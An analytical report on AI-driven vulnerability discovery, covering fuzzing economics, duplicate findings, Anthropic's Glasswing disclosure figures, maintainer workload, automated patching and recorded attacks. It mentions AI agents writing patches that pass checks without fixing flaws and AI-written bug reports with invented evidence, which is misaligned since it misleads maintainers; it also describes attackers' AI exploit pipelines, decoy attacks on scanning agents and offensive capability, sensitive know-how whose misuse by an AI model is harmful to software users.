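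An attacker therefore gains little by using more machines than a careful defender. If the defender runs 32 machines for a day and fixes the 15 bugs they find, an attacker with 64 machines finds about one more, and needs 1,024 machines to find five. But if the defender finds ten bugs using one machine and doesn't fix them, an attacker with 32 machines can find all ten in 45 minutes.

Böhme and Falk apply this to Google, which was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stop finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as that would find at most about five more. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with only twice Google's machines would have at most a 15% chance of finding even one. That looks too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase is 0.75 of a bug per doubling,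 so the chance could be as high as one in two. For an attacker who needs only one critical bug, that chance might be worth the cost of the machines.

The study simulated extra machines by running ordinary campaigns and dividing the recorded times by the number of machines. The result that twice the machines halves the time is therefore largely an assumption, and it requires the machines to share every useful input instantly. In a small test, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their inputs covered much less new code than 32 that did. The finding that new bugs take increasing amounts of computing to find is better supported, because it comes from how the fuzzers' finds slowed down over time.

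### When a model changes the search

The law describes a fuzzer that keeps choosing inputs in the same way. A language model can change how likely the fuzzer is to hit a particular bug. For example, when a model writes a generator that computes the greeting card's checksum, it removes that obstacle at once. Getting the same effect by adding machines would require doubling their number 32 times.

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers for comments, Cornelius Aschermann similarly replied that better ways of changing inputs can cut the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Gondar's results fit this, since adding models helped far more than adding processor cores. So for a defender who has already searched, an attacker with a better tool is a serious threat, while one with the same tool and a larger budget is a modest one.

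Once both sides have the same model, diminishing returns seem to set in again. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, all originally found by an analyzer from the researchers' company, AISLE. Each model received the relevant source files but no description of the flaw. The best model found 65 vulnerabilities in four runs, and all ten models together found 84 in 40 runs, only 19 more for ten times as many runs. This is weak evidence that the number of runs needed grows exponentially, because there were only 95 vulnerabilities to find.

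Switching models uncovered more vulnerabilities than repeating the search with the same one. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four runs of the strongest model found 65 for $128. A defender who searches with only one model may miss flaws that an attacker can find cheaply with another.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

A defender who finds a flaw deprives an attacker of it only if the attacker already has it or would have found it later. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that two parties are unlikely to find the same flaw, and that searching for flaws therefore does little to reduce the number available to attackers.

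RAND, a US research organization, later measured how often other people found the zero-days in a private stockpile. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reports that others had found and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. According to CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years, and the average zero-day survived for 6.9 years.

Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, give much higher figures than RAND, from a study they wrote with Christopher Morris. Of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate was 19% after 90 days, more than 20 times RAND's figure for the same period.

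Herr and Schneier point out that the two studies measured different things. RAND started with flaws that somebody was keeping secret and counted how many became public. If a second organization found one and also kept it secret, RAND couldn't count it, so its 5.7% figure probably underestimates rediscovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris measured how often a second party finds a flaw at all. Their sample probably includes more of the easy flaws that several people notice, and Herr and Schneier suggest that study's highest rate, 21%, as a possible upper bound.

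The age of the software may matter too. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure. In the model, attackers and defenders shared 9% of their bugs in young software but only 0.8% in mature software. Moussouris concluded that paying people to build better search tools, such as fuzzers, would drain attackers' stockpiles faster than paying for individual bugs.

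Language models appear to have raised the overlap sharply. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel's security list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Tarreau says most of the reports are now correct, and that different people report the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, reported duplicates arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, saw duplicates during embargoes, when people who know of a flaw agree to keep it private. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once.

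Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained about "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret". Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic assign each copy of their model a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

These reports are good evidence that researchers who use similar models in similar ways find many of the same flaws. They are weaker evidence about attackers, who don't file reports and may search differently. An unusual method can still find mostly new bugs. Only three of the 40 bugs that AFuzz found in V8 were duplicates, although Google was searching the same code with its own fuzzers and Big Sleep.

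The overlap is also uneven. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, the typical model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript projects but only 31% of those in C projects, which included OpenSSL and curl. The same tool can also miss a flaw on one run and find it on another, and an attacker can repeat a search. When Park and Yun reran AFuzz on its 21 known bugs, a single attempt succeeded only about 30% of the time, but five attempts found 15 of them.

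High overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders once a flaw is repaired, but it helps attackers until then. If an attacker holds 100 secret flaws, about six would become public in a year at RAND's rate, while at the rate for Samba, defenders might find about a third. Repairing those would make them useless to the attacker. But when a defender finds a flaw with a widely available model, somebody else may also find it before the fix is ready.

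### How many flaws are left?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides search harder. They assume that a program has N vulnerabilities, that each side finds a random selection, and that nobody adds new ones. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have this many that the defender doesn't know about:

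A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds ten, the defender will on average find only one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days. At 90 each, the number drops back to nine, and at 100 it reaches zero. More searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half, further searching helps the defender because few flaws remain for the attacker alone to find.

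Garfinkel and Dafoe also thought automated discovery might increase the overlap between the vulnerabilities that attackers and defenders find, which would favor defenders. The duplicate reports of 2026 support that prediction. They considered the short-term effect ambiguous, but expected defenders to benefit in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of the vulnerabilities faster than programmers introduced new ones.

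The formula favors defenders because it removes a vulnerability from the attacker's supply as soon as the defender finds it, with no delay for writing and installing a fix. The attacker's supply of zero-days shrinks once each side has found more than half of the vulnerabilities, but many can remain. With 10,000 vulnerabilities instead of 100, an attacker would still have 900 zero-days after each side had found 90%.

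*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) reached a less favorable conclusion for defenders by examining how quickly discoveries slow down. In its equation, the number of new vulnerabilities found per week is C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the initial rate of discovery, and α (alpha) measures how quickly that rate falls. A low α means the searcher keeps finding new kinds of flaws after the easy ones are gone, an ability Lohn and Jackson call creativity.

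They put α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for the crowds of people who report bugs for rewards. They also imagined an AI system with the crowd's starting rate and one-tenth of its α. The table shows the weekly rates from their equation, with the fuzzer's α set at 3.

| Searcher | α | New finds in week 1 | Week 10 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 3 | 85.5 | 0.09 | less than 0.001 |
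| Human crowd | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Imagined creative AI | 0.04 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The fuzzer starts much faster but is almost finished after ten weeks. Whenever α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit, so a defender who searches before releasing a program can leave very little for an attacker with the same tool. When α is below 1, the total in the equation has no limit, and both sides can keep finding flaws for years. Böhme and Falk found a law in which each doubling of effort finds one more bug, which corresponds to an α of exactly 1.

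Lohn and Jackson worried that more creative tools could help attackers by steadily supplying new flaws. A tool that was faster but no more creative would be better for a defender who wants to clean up a program before release. They also calculated that getting patches onto users' machines sooner could matter more than automating either patches or exploits. The rates they started with are rough. The fuzzer's rate comes from 18 days of tests on the video library FFmpeg and counts distinct bugs, many of which may not be vulnerabilities.

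Nobody seems to have measured α for a current language model, but there is some indirect evidence from FFmpeg. Others had fuzzed it for years before Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it several hundred times, for about $10,000, and found several more vulnerabilities, including the 16-year-old one. They also got several dozen findings from a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000. The models can find flaws that fuzzers had stopped finding. It isn't clear how soon the models will also stop finding new ones, because Carlini and colleagues don't show how the rate of discovery changed over the runs.

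Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, so defenders should not expect to run out of flaws. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing which implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of bad behavior. Spring recommends spending on distributing fixes quickly and on systems that can withstand a successful attack.

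The theorem rules out a universal method for finding every flaw, but it doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited number. A programmer can prove that the repaired greeting-card parser never copies more than 100 characters. Spring's advice is stronger than the proof because large programs keep changing, and each change can introduce flaws.

An unlimited supply wouldn't necessarily favor attackers either. If each new flaw costs twice as much to find as the last, an attacker will run out of money while many flaws remain. The cost of finding the next flaw matters more than the total number of flaws, and a defender can estimate that cost. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The more species the survey has found only once, the more it has probably missed. Böhme tested the method on six programs with about eight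 months of AFL runs, and the estimates were reasonably accurate.

Such an estimate covers only what the same tool could find. A fuzzer that keeps producing the same five crashes has nearly finished its search, but a model that reads the code may find a new bug on its first day.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to gain in the long run, and cite the history of fuzzing. The first large-scale use of fuzzers did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as some people had feared, but fuzzers later became a standard part of defense through projects such as OSS-Fuzz. The researchers think language models will follow the same course, with developers using them to fix bugs before releasing code. They also warn that the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

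This forecast assumes that defenders will search first and repair what they find. Fuzzers made that easier because they run out of new bugs fairly quickly and don't write exploits. Google also paid for much of the searching. Language models can write exploits, and they may keep finding flaws for longer. The history of fuzzing shows defenders can gain an advantage from a tool available to everyone, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so again without a similar subsidy. Anthropic also sells the models it expects to benefit defenders.

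In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, software security researcher Mathias Payer (2026) thinks that current agents favor attackers. Payer expects exploits to become cheap and developers to face a flood of valid bug reports, though code may improve as projects adopt the same tools. This view depends on exploitation getting cheaper sooner than repair does, which is why Payer is most interested in automating patches.

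Park and Yun see a similar imbalance: attackers can automate their searches, while defenders still need people to check reports and patches, which is hardest on organizations with little money. But attackers also have to check their finds. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reports that searching agents flag more possible flaws than their budget lets them test. It presents RedHerring, a system that exploits this limit by adding harmless decoys to a program's code to waste the agents' effort. With the decoys in place and the same budget, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities.

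That weakens Park and Yun's argument but doesn't refute it. A false alarm costs an attacker some model fees, and an automated test can often detect it. A maintainer also has to make sure that a patch doesn't break anything for the software's users, which takes a person's time.

Pesoli and colleagues are more hopeful about defenders. They argue that the most expensive exploits were mainly a product for governments, brokers and companies that sell attack tools, whereas language models cut the cost of work that defenders need, such as understanding code, writing test cases and drafting fixes. They therefore expect the main effect to be more repairs rather than more attacks. This view depends on most bugs remaining hard to turn into usable attacks. OpenAI's Linux run, published six months later, weakens that assumption because its agents turned more than half of the flaws they reproduced into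 root exploits. So far, though, recorded attacks don't show that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are exploited unusually often. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026, about the usual share.

These forecasts can each be right about different software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. Google searches V8 every day and may already have found most of the bugs current tools can find there. A library with two volunteer maintainers may never have been searched thoroughly. A better model released to everyone at once could help V8's defenders and the library's attackers.

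## Can defenders repair flaws as fast as they are found?

A few well-staffed projects have kept up so far, but most open-source projects have not. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, roughly 17 times its usual monthly number in 2025. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and it knew of fixes for about one in eight of them.

### Firefox and its hundred developers

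Mozilla's developers began working with Anthropic's models in February. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 vulnerabilities, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how engineers added AI models to the company's existing fuzzing system. On each of many temporary virtual machines, a model searched one source file for bugs and wrote tests to check its suspicions. Mozilla then discarded reports of bugs it already knew about, and engineers triaged the rest, wrote and tested fixes, and prepared the releases. Once this system was running, switching to a newer model was easy. But much of the system depends on Firefox's own code, tools and procedures,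 so another project would have to build its own version.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Engineers base the rating on the type of memory error in the sanitizer's report and generally don't build an exploit to check it. Some of the 180 may therefore be useless to an attacker, but not building exploits leaves engineers more time for repairs.

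Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, whereas in 2025 it usually fixed 20 to 30 a month. More than 100 people contributed code, and others handled triage, testing and releases. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs, and Mozilla found another 111 itself, some with models and some with older methods such as fuzzing.

These figures count fixes, so they don't show how many known bugs were still waiting. Mozilla also says it hasn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Still, a project with a hundred programmers who know the code can increase its repair rate more than tenfold within a few months, but few open-source projects have even ten such programmers.

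Mozilla also benefited from a repair that covered many bugs at once. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared JavaScript objects. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs that the models' many attempts at this kind of escape had failed.

### Where 37,966 findings went

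Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws as part of Project Glasswing, its limited-access program for Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks what happens to the findings. The table uses the dashboard's counts for November 2 and percentages calculated from them.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the earlier group | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
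| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed | 4.9% |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates | 8.5% |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | 13.4% |
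| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported | 9.6% |
| Patched by the project | 629 | 12.4% of those reported | 1.7% |

Most of the 5,087 reports to maintainers skipped the outside review, often because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 flaws that the outside firms confirmed. More than 4,000 of those confirmed flaws have not gone to a maintainer. Somebody else had already reported some of these, but Anthropic says it is holding back many others because it lacks the capacity to report them.

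The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, so the reviewed candidates may not be typical of the rest. The rate also includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary users can't reach the faulty code.

Severity ratings give limited help in deciding what to review first when most findings are rated high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

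### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

Garrity tracks the program for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between early September and November 2, while duplicates rose from two to about 1,670. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the figure of 217 to a wider audience.

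Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic. The company's ledger has a separate entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's 629 is the number of reported flaws for which Anthropic knows that the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference.

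The larger figure is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired. In September, Garrity noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers therefore patched about 208 more flaws in two months, 14 times as many as VulnCheck reported. But that is still one new fix for every 57 new candidates, so VulnCheck is right that flaws are being found far faster than maintainers repair them.

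VulnCheck's other main measure is how many CVE numbers are credited to Anthropic. It counts 442, about 0.5% of the year's total. CVE numbers are a poor guide to how much work a project has done, because one number can cover many bugs. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

The share of patched flaws is low partly because many reports are recent. Garrity's September figures imply that about 2,600 findings had reached maintainers by then, so maintainers have had about half of the 5,087 for two months or less. Some duplicates may also be flaws that a project fixed after someone else reported them. Garrity found 18 cases in which the patch came before Anthropic's report, so users of those projects were protected without Anthropic's work.

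Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that patches take a long time to create. Earlier counts support this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by August 26. They have since reviewed another 1,368, or about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its backlog to maintainers.

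The confirmation rate is also in question. The number of confirmed flaws has risen by 1,433 since the August figures, which is more than the number of new reviews. Either the firms changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic changed how it counts.

In October, Anthropic opened a free scanning service called OSS Scanner (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that sign up can receive findings without waiting for outside review, but their maintainers then have to check the findings themselves.

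### On the receiving end

In *Handling Your First GHSA*, Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security, cites a count of 88,601 CVE records from January 1 to October 29, 2026, up 125% from the same period in 2025. Many of these records concern open-source projects, where the people who check the reports, write the fixes and publish the releases are mostly unpaid volunteers.

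One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the reports sent to the project changed. At first, AI-written reports were polite, confident and worthless. One described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session as proof. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws.

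By September curl was again receiving many security reports, but now most were accurate and worthless ones had become rare. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and Stenberg finds that better reports take longer. Once somebody has confirmed a flaw, repairing it is usually quick. Many reports turn out to be duplicates or describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. Stenberg has seen no similar rise in ordinary bug reports to curl or in proposed changes to its code.

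Anthropic's own reports to curl fit that description. Garrity says that the first five findings from Mythos were one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the curl team decided that 19 of 34 later reports from OSS Scanner were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. So about a quarter of the 25 assessed reports described a vulnerability, far below 94.2%. The two rates measure different things, because a report can describe a real bug that curl's maintainers don't consider a security problem. Cornelißen adds that the figures for the 34 reports come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what the project called an "avalanche".

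The radare2 project received accurate reports, but there were too many of them. It has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, pancake, who works on it as a hobby. Its rules call for disclosing and fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Anthropic sent 372 findings in one email, so meeting that deadline would have required a fix about every four minutes. pancake had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year, but that had not prepared the project for Anthropic's list.

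pancake's employer, the security company NowSecure, allowed a couple of weeks of paid time for the repairs. Working with Claude Opus 5.5 and a cheaper DeepSeek model, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. Few people could have done that without AI, and few hobby projects have an employer willing to pay for it. The search for similar mistakes nearby then expanded the original 372 reports to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and some problems that would require a broader redesign.

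GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the work before contacting anyone. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, which Wolf and Cochran describe, cut thousands of findings to 99 reports, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a news report from Taiwan. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. They spent about two days on each project.

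By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed about 80% of the 120 findings from KIberschutz, the author's own scanning project, which checked every finding before reporting it. Both efforts were small, and the six MDASH projects had all received support from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been better prepared than most. Even so, the results suggest that maintainers fix a much larger share of reports when somebody else has checked them first.

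A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues turn this into a cost model. They separate the cost of generating candidates from the costs of checking them, preparing a fix and getting it through the maintainer's review and release. If every candidate costs the same to generate and check, their equations reduce to this:

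cost per accepted fix = (g + v) / p + r + t

Here g is the cost of generating one candidate, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the share of candidates that are genuine vulnerabilities. For each genuine vulnerability, r is the cost of preparing a patch and tests, and t is the cost of the maintainer's review and release. Dividing by p includes the cost of false leads in the cost of each genuine vulnerability.

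Suppose somebody scans the greeting-card library and gets 1,000 candidate flaws. The numbers in this example are invented. An hour of skilled work costs $100. Checking a candidate takes one hour, preparing a fix takes two, and the maintainer's review and release take three.

| Invented case | Cost of generating a candidate | Genuine share | Cost per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | 20% | $1,010 |
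| The model becomes free | $0 | 20% | $1,000 |
| A cheaper model with more false leads | $1 | 10% | $1,510 |
| A more expensive, more accurate model | $20 | 80% | $650 |

Making the model free would cut the cost of each fix by 1%. Halving the price of each candidate flaw would raise the cost of each fix by about 50% if the share of candidates that are genuine also halved. Paying ten times as much per candidate would save money if four in five were genuine. A company that advertises a low cost per candidate could therefore be promoting the tool that costs maintainers the most.

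In the model, the maintainers' workload also depends on how much of the work the finder does. With the starting values, the scan finds 200 genuine flaws among 1,000 candidates for $2,000. If the finder sends all the candidates unchecked, the maintainers need 2,000 hours to check and repair them, which would take a volunteer working ten hours a week about four years. If the finder checks the candidates and prepares the fixes, the same volunteer needs 600 hours, or a little over a year.

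Published figures also suggest that checking reported flaws can cost more than searching for them. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour reviewing each finding would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. For the 112 Firefox reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla early in 2026, Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The range is wide because they had to assume the hours and wages.

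The equation treats every accepted fix as equally valuable, which makes a tool that finds many trivial flaws look better than it is. It also assumes that the time per report stays the same, but in Stenberg's experience, accurate reports take longer. Pesoli and colleagues recommend publishing accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, along with the number of candidates and the total cost.

### Can models write the fixes too?

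A model that can find a flaw might also be able to repair it, which would ease the shortage of maintainers. DARPA, the US defense research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Seven teams entered automated systems in the final in August 2025. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of real open-source code.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

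DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per task, but this covers more than fixes. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a patch, proof that a flaw exists, or an assessment of somebody else's bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overestimates the cost of a patch in normal use because it includes the cost of finding flaws and counts seven teams' work on the same problems.

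A patch can also stop a crash without repairing the flaw. Team Atlanta gives the example of a Java program patched to catch every error at its entry point and carry on. The original input no longer crashes the program, but the faulty code is still there.

To see how often this happens, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and coding tools on the 63 crashes from the final. Each agent received the project's code, the crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. Software checked whether each patch compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped the input from causing a crash. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

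The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had fixed 33. But of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% were wrong with the best combinations and about 40% with the weakest. In all, 145 patches for 34 of the 63 flaws passed the checks without properly fixing the flaw.

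The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behavior. In the greeting card example, such a patch might reject any message over 50 characters. It would stop the crash and pass the test that opens the "hi" card, but legitimate 80-character cards would no longer open. Another common fault was fixing the symptom but not the cause. A patch might check the length when a user opens a card from a file but not when it arrives by email, so an attacker could still use the flaw. The maintainer might then close the report, believing the program was safe.

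Running several agents and having a model choose among their patches helped a little. The combined system matched or beat the best single agent, and three agents did as well on average as larger groups. The model could choose only from the patches it was given, so a flaw that every agent misunderstood stayed unrepaired.

These tests use models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones will probably do better. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, tested agents on 51 of the AIxCC flaws without giving them the crashes. Over three trials, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 of the flaws and fixed 42 of those at least once. Finding cost an average of $10.91 per trial, and drafting a fix cost $1.19.

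Tests on known bugs can also make models look better than they are, because a model may have memorized the published patch, which a real zero-day doesn't have. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a September study by Shen, Li and colleagues, which found that about one fix in four was a memorized patch. The study also found that checking only whether the crash had stopped inflated success rates 1.83 times on average.

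Repair success also depends on where the mistake is. The repair system in *Prism* (2026) fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC vulnerabilities. It fixed 90% of the 71 where the code that needed changing appeared in the crash's stack trace, but only 13 of the 21 (62%) where it did not. A high average can therefore come largely from flaws whose repair is near the crash, which a maintainer would also find fairly easy to fix.

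pancake's experience was similar. Anthropic had supplied patches with the 372 reports, and many needed rework because they treated the symptom, ignored a design decision or left the same mistake in neighboring code. Models still made the repairs much faster, because pancake knew the program and could correct them.

In the cost model, automated patching mainly reduces r, the cost of preparing a fix. It reduces t, the cost of the maintainer's review, only if the patch is easier to check than to write. If one in five patches that pass every test is wrong, each one still needs a careful review. In the invented example, free drafting would cut the cost per accepted fix from $1,010 to $810. The savings would be much larger if a model could also check the candidates reliably, because false leads and the work of checking them make up half of the total.

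### From the fix to the user's machine

Of the 55 flaws that maintainers fixed during the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, only 14 had a fix in an official release by November 15, so people using the latest releases were still exposed to the other 41. Anthropic says that fixes have been released for the 629 flaws it counts as patched, but that users may not have installed those fixes.

The person who writes the fix often can't shorten this delay. A library's maintainer can publish a new version in an afternoon, but projects that use the library then have to include that version, and their users have to update. Older versions that a project still supports may need a separate patch. Bressers calls fixes missing from released versions a problem that nobody really knows how to solve.

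Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. In May it published a small sample early because it wanted other projects to start using the same methods. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

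The delay matters because many attacks begin after a flaw is public. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's data on 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published. For the other 71%, the first known attack came later, when faster updates could have protected at least some victims.

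## What do recorded attacks show?

Attackers used language models to write exploits in 2026, and one operator automated the whole process from reading a published fix to attacking websites. None of the main cases Google described appears to have started with a fuzzer. The number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited has risen this year, but far more slowly than the number published.

It is harder to establish what attackers have done with AI than to test in a laboratory what they could do with current models, because investigators know only about the attacks that somebody notices. The main public evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which investigates hacking groups, and VulnCheck, which records flaws that attackers are known to have used.

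### A zero-day that caused no crash

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. The attackers would still have needed a valid username and password.

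GTIG told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it, and a patch is now available. The case shows that criminals had a new exploit, but not that they broke into anything with it.

GTIG has high confidence that a model, probably not Google's own Gemini, helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is the style of the exploit code, which had textbook formatting, long explanations for learners and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

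Fuzzing probably played no part, because the flaw was a logic bug, like the one in the greeting card that opens with a blank password. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that wrongly treated something as trusted. GTIG considers models better suited than fuzzers to finding bugs of this kind.

The same report describes hackers linked to governments using models to study vulnerabilities. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Another group looked for flaws in router software. Some attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which helps a model recognize similar mistakes. AFuzz uses V8's old bugs in much the same way. GTIG doesn't connect these cases to particular break-ins.

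### From a published fix to an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that the group named exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that investigators found it on a server its operator had left exposed. The system monitors popular web software for patches and compares the code before and after each one. Its language models use the differences to infer what the flaw was and draft an exploit, which the system runs automatically.

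GTIG believes this is the first cyberattack that AI has run from start to finish. Two months earlier, it said it hadn't seen attackers use a fully automated system of this kind against real targets.

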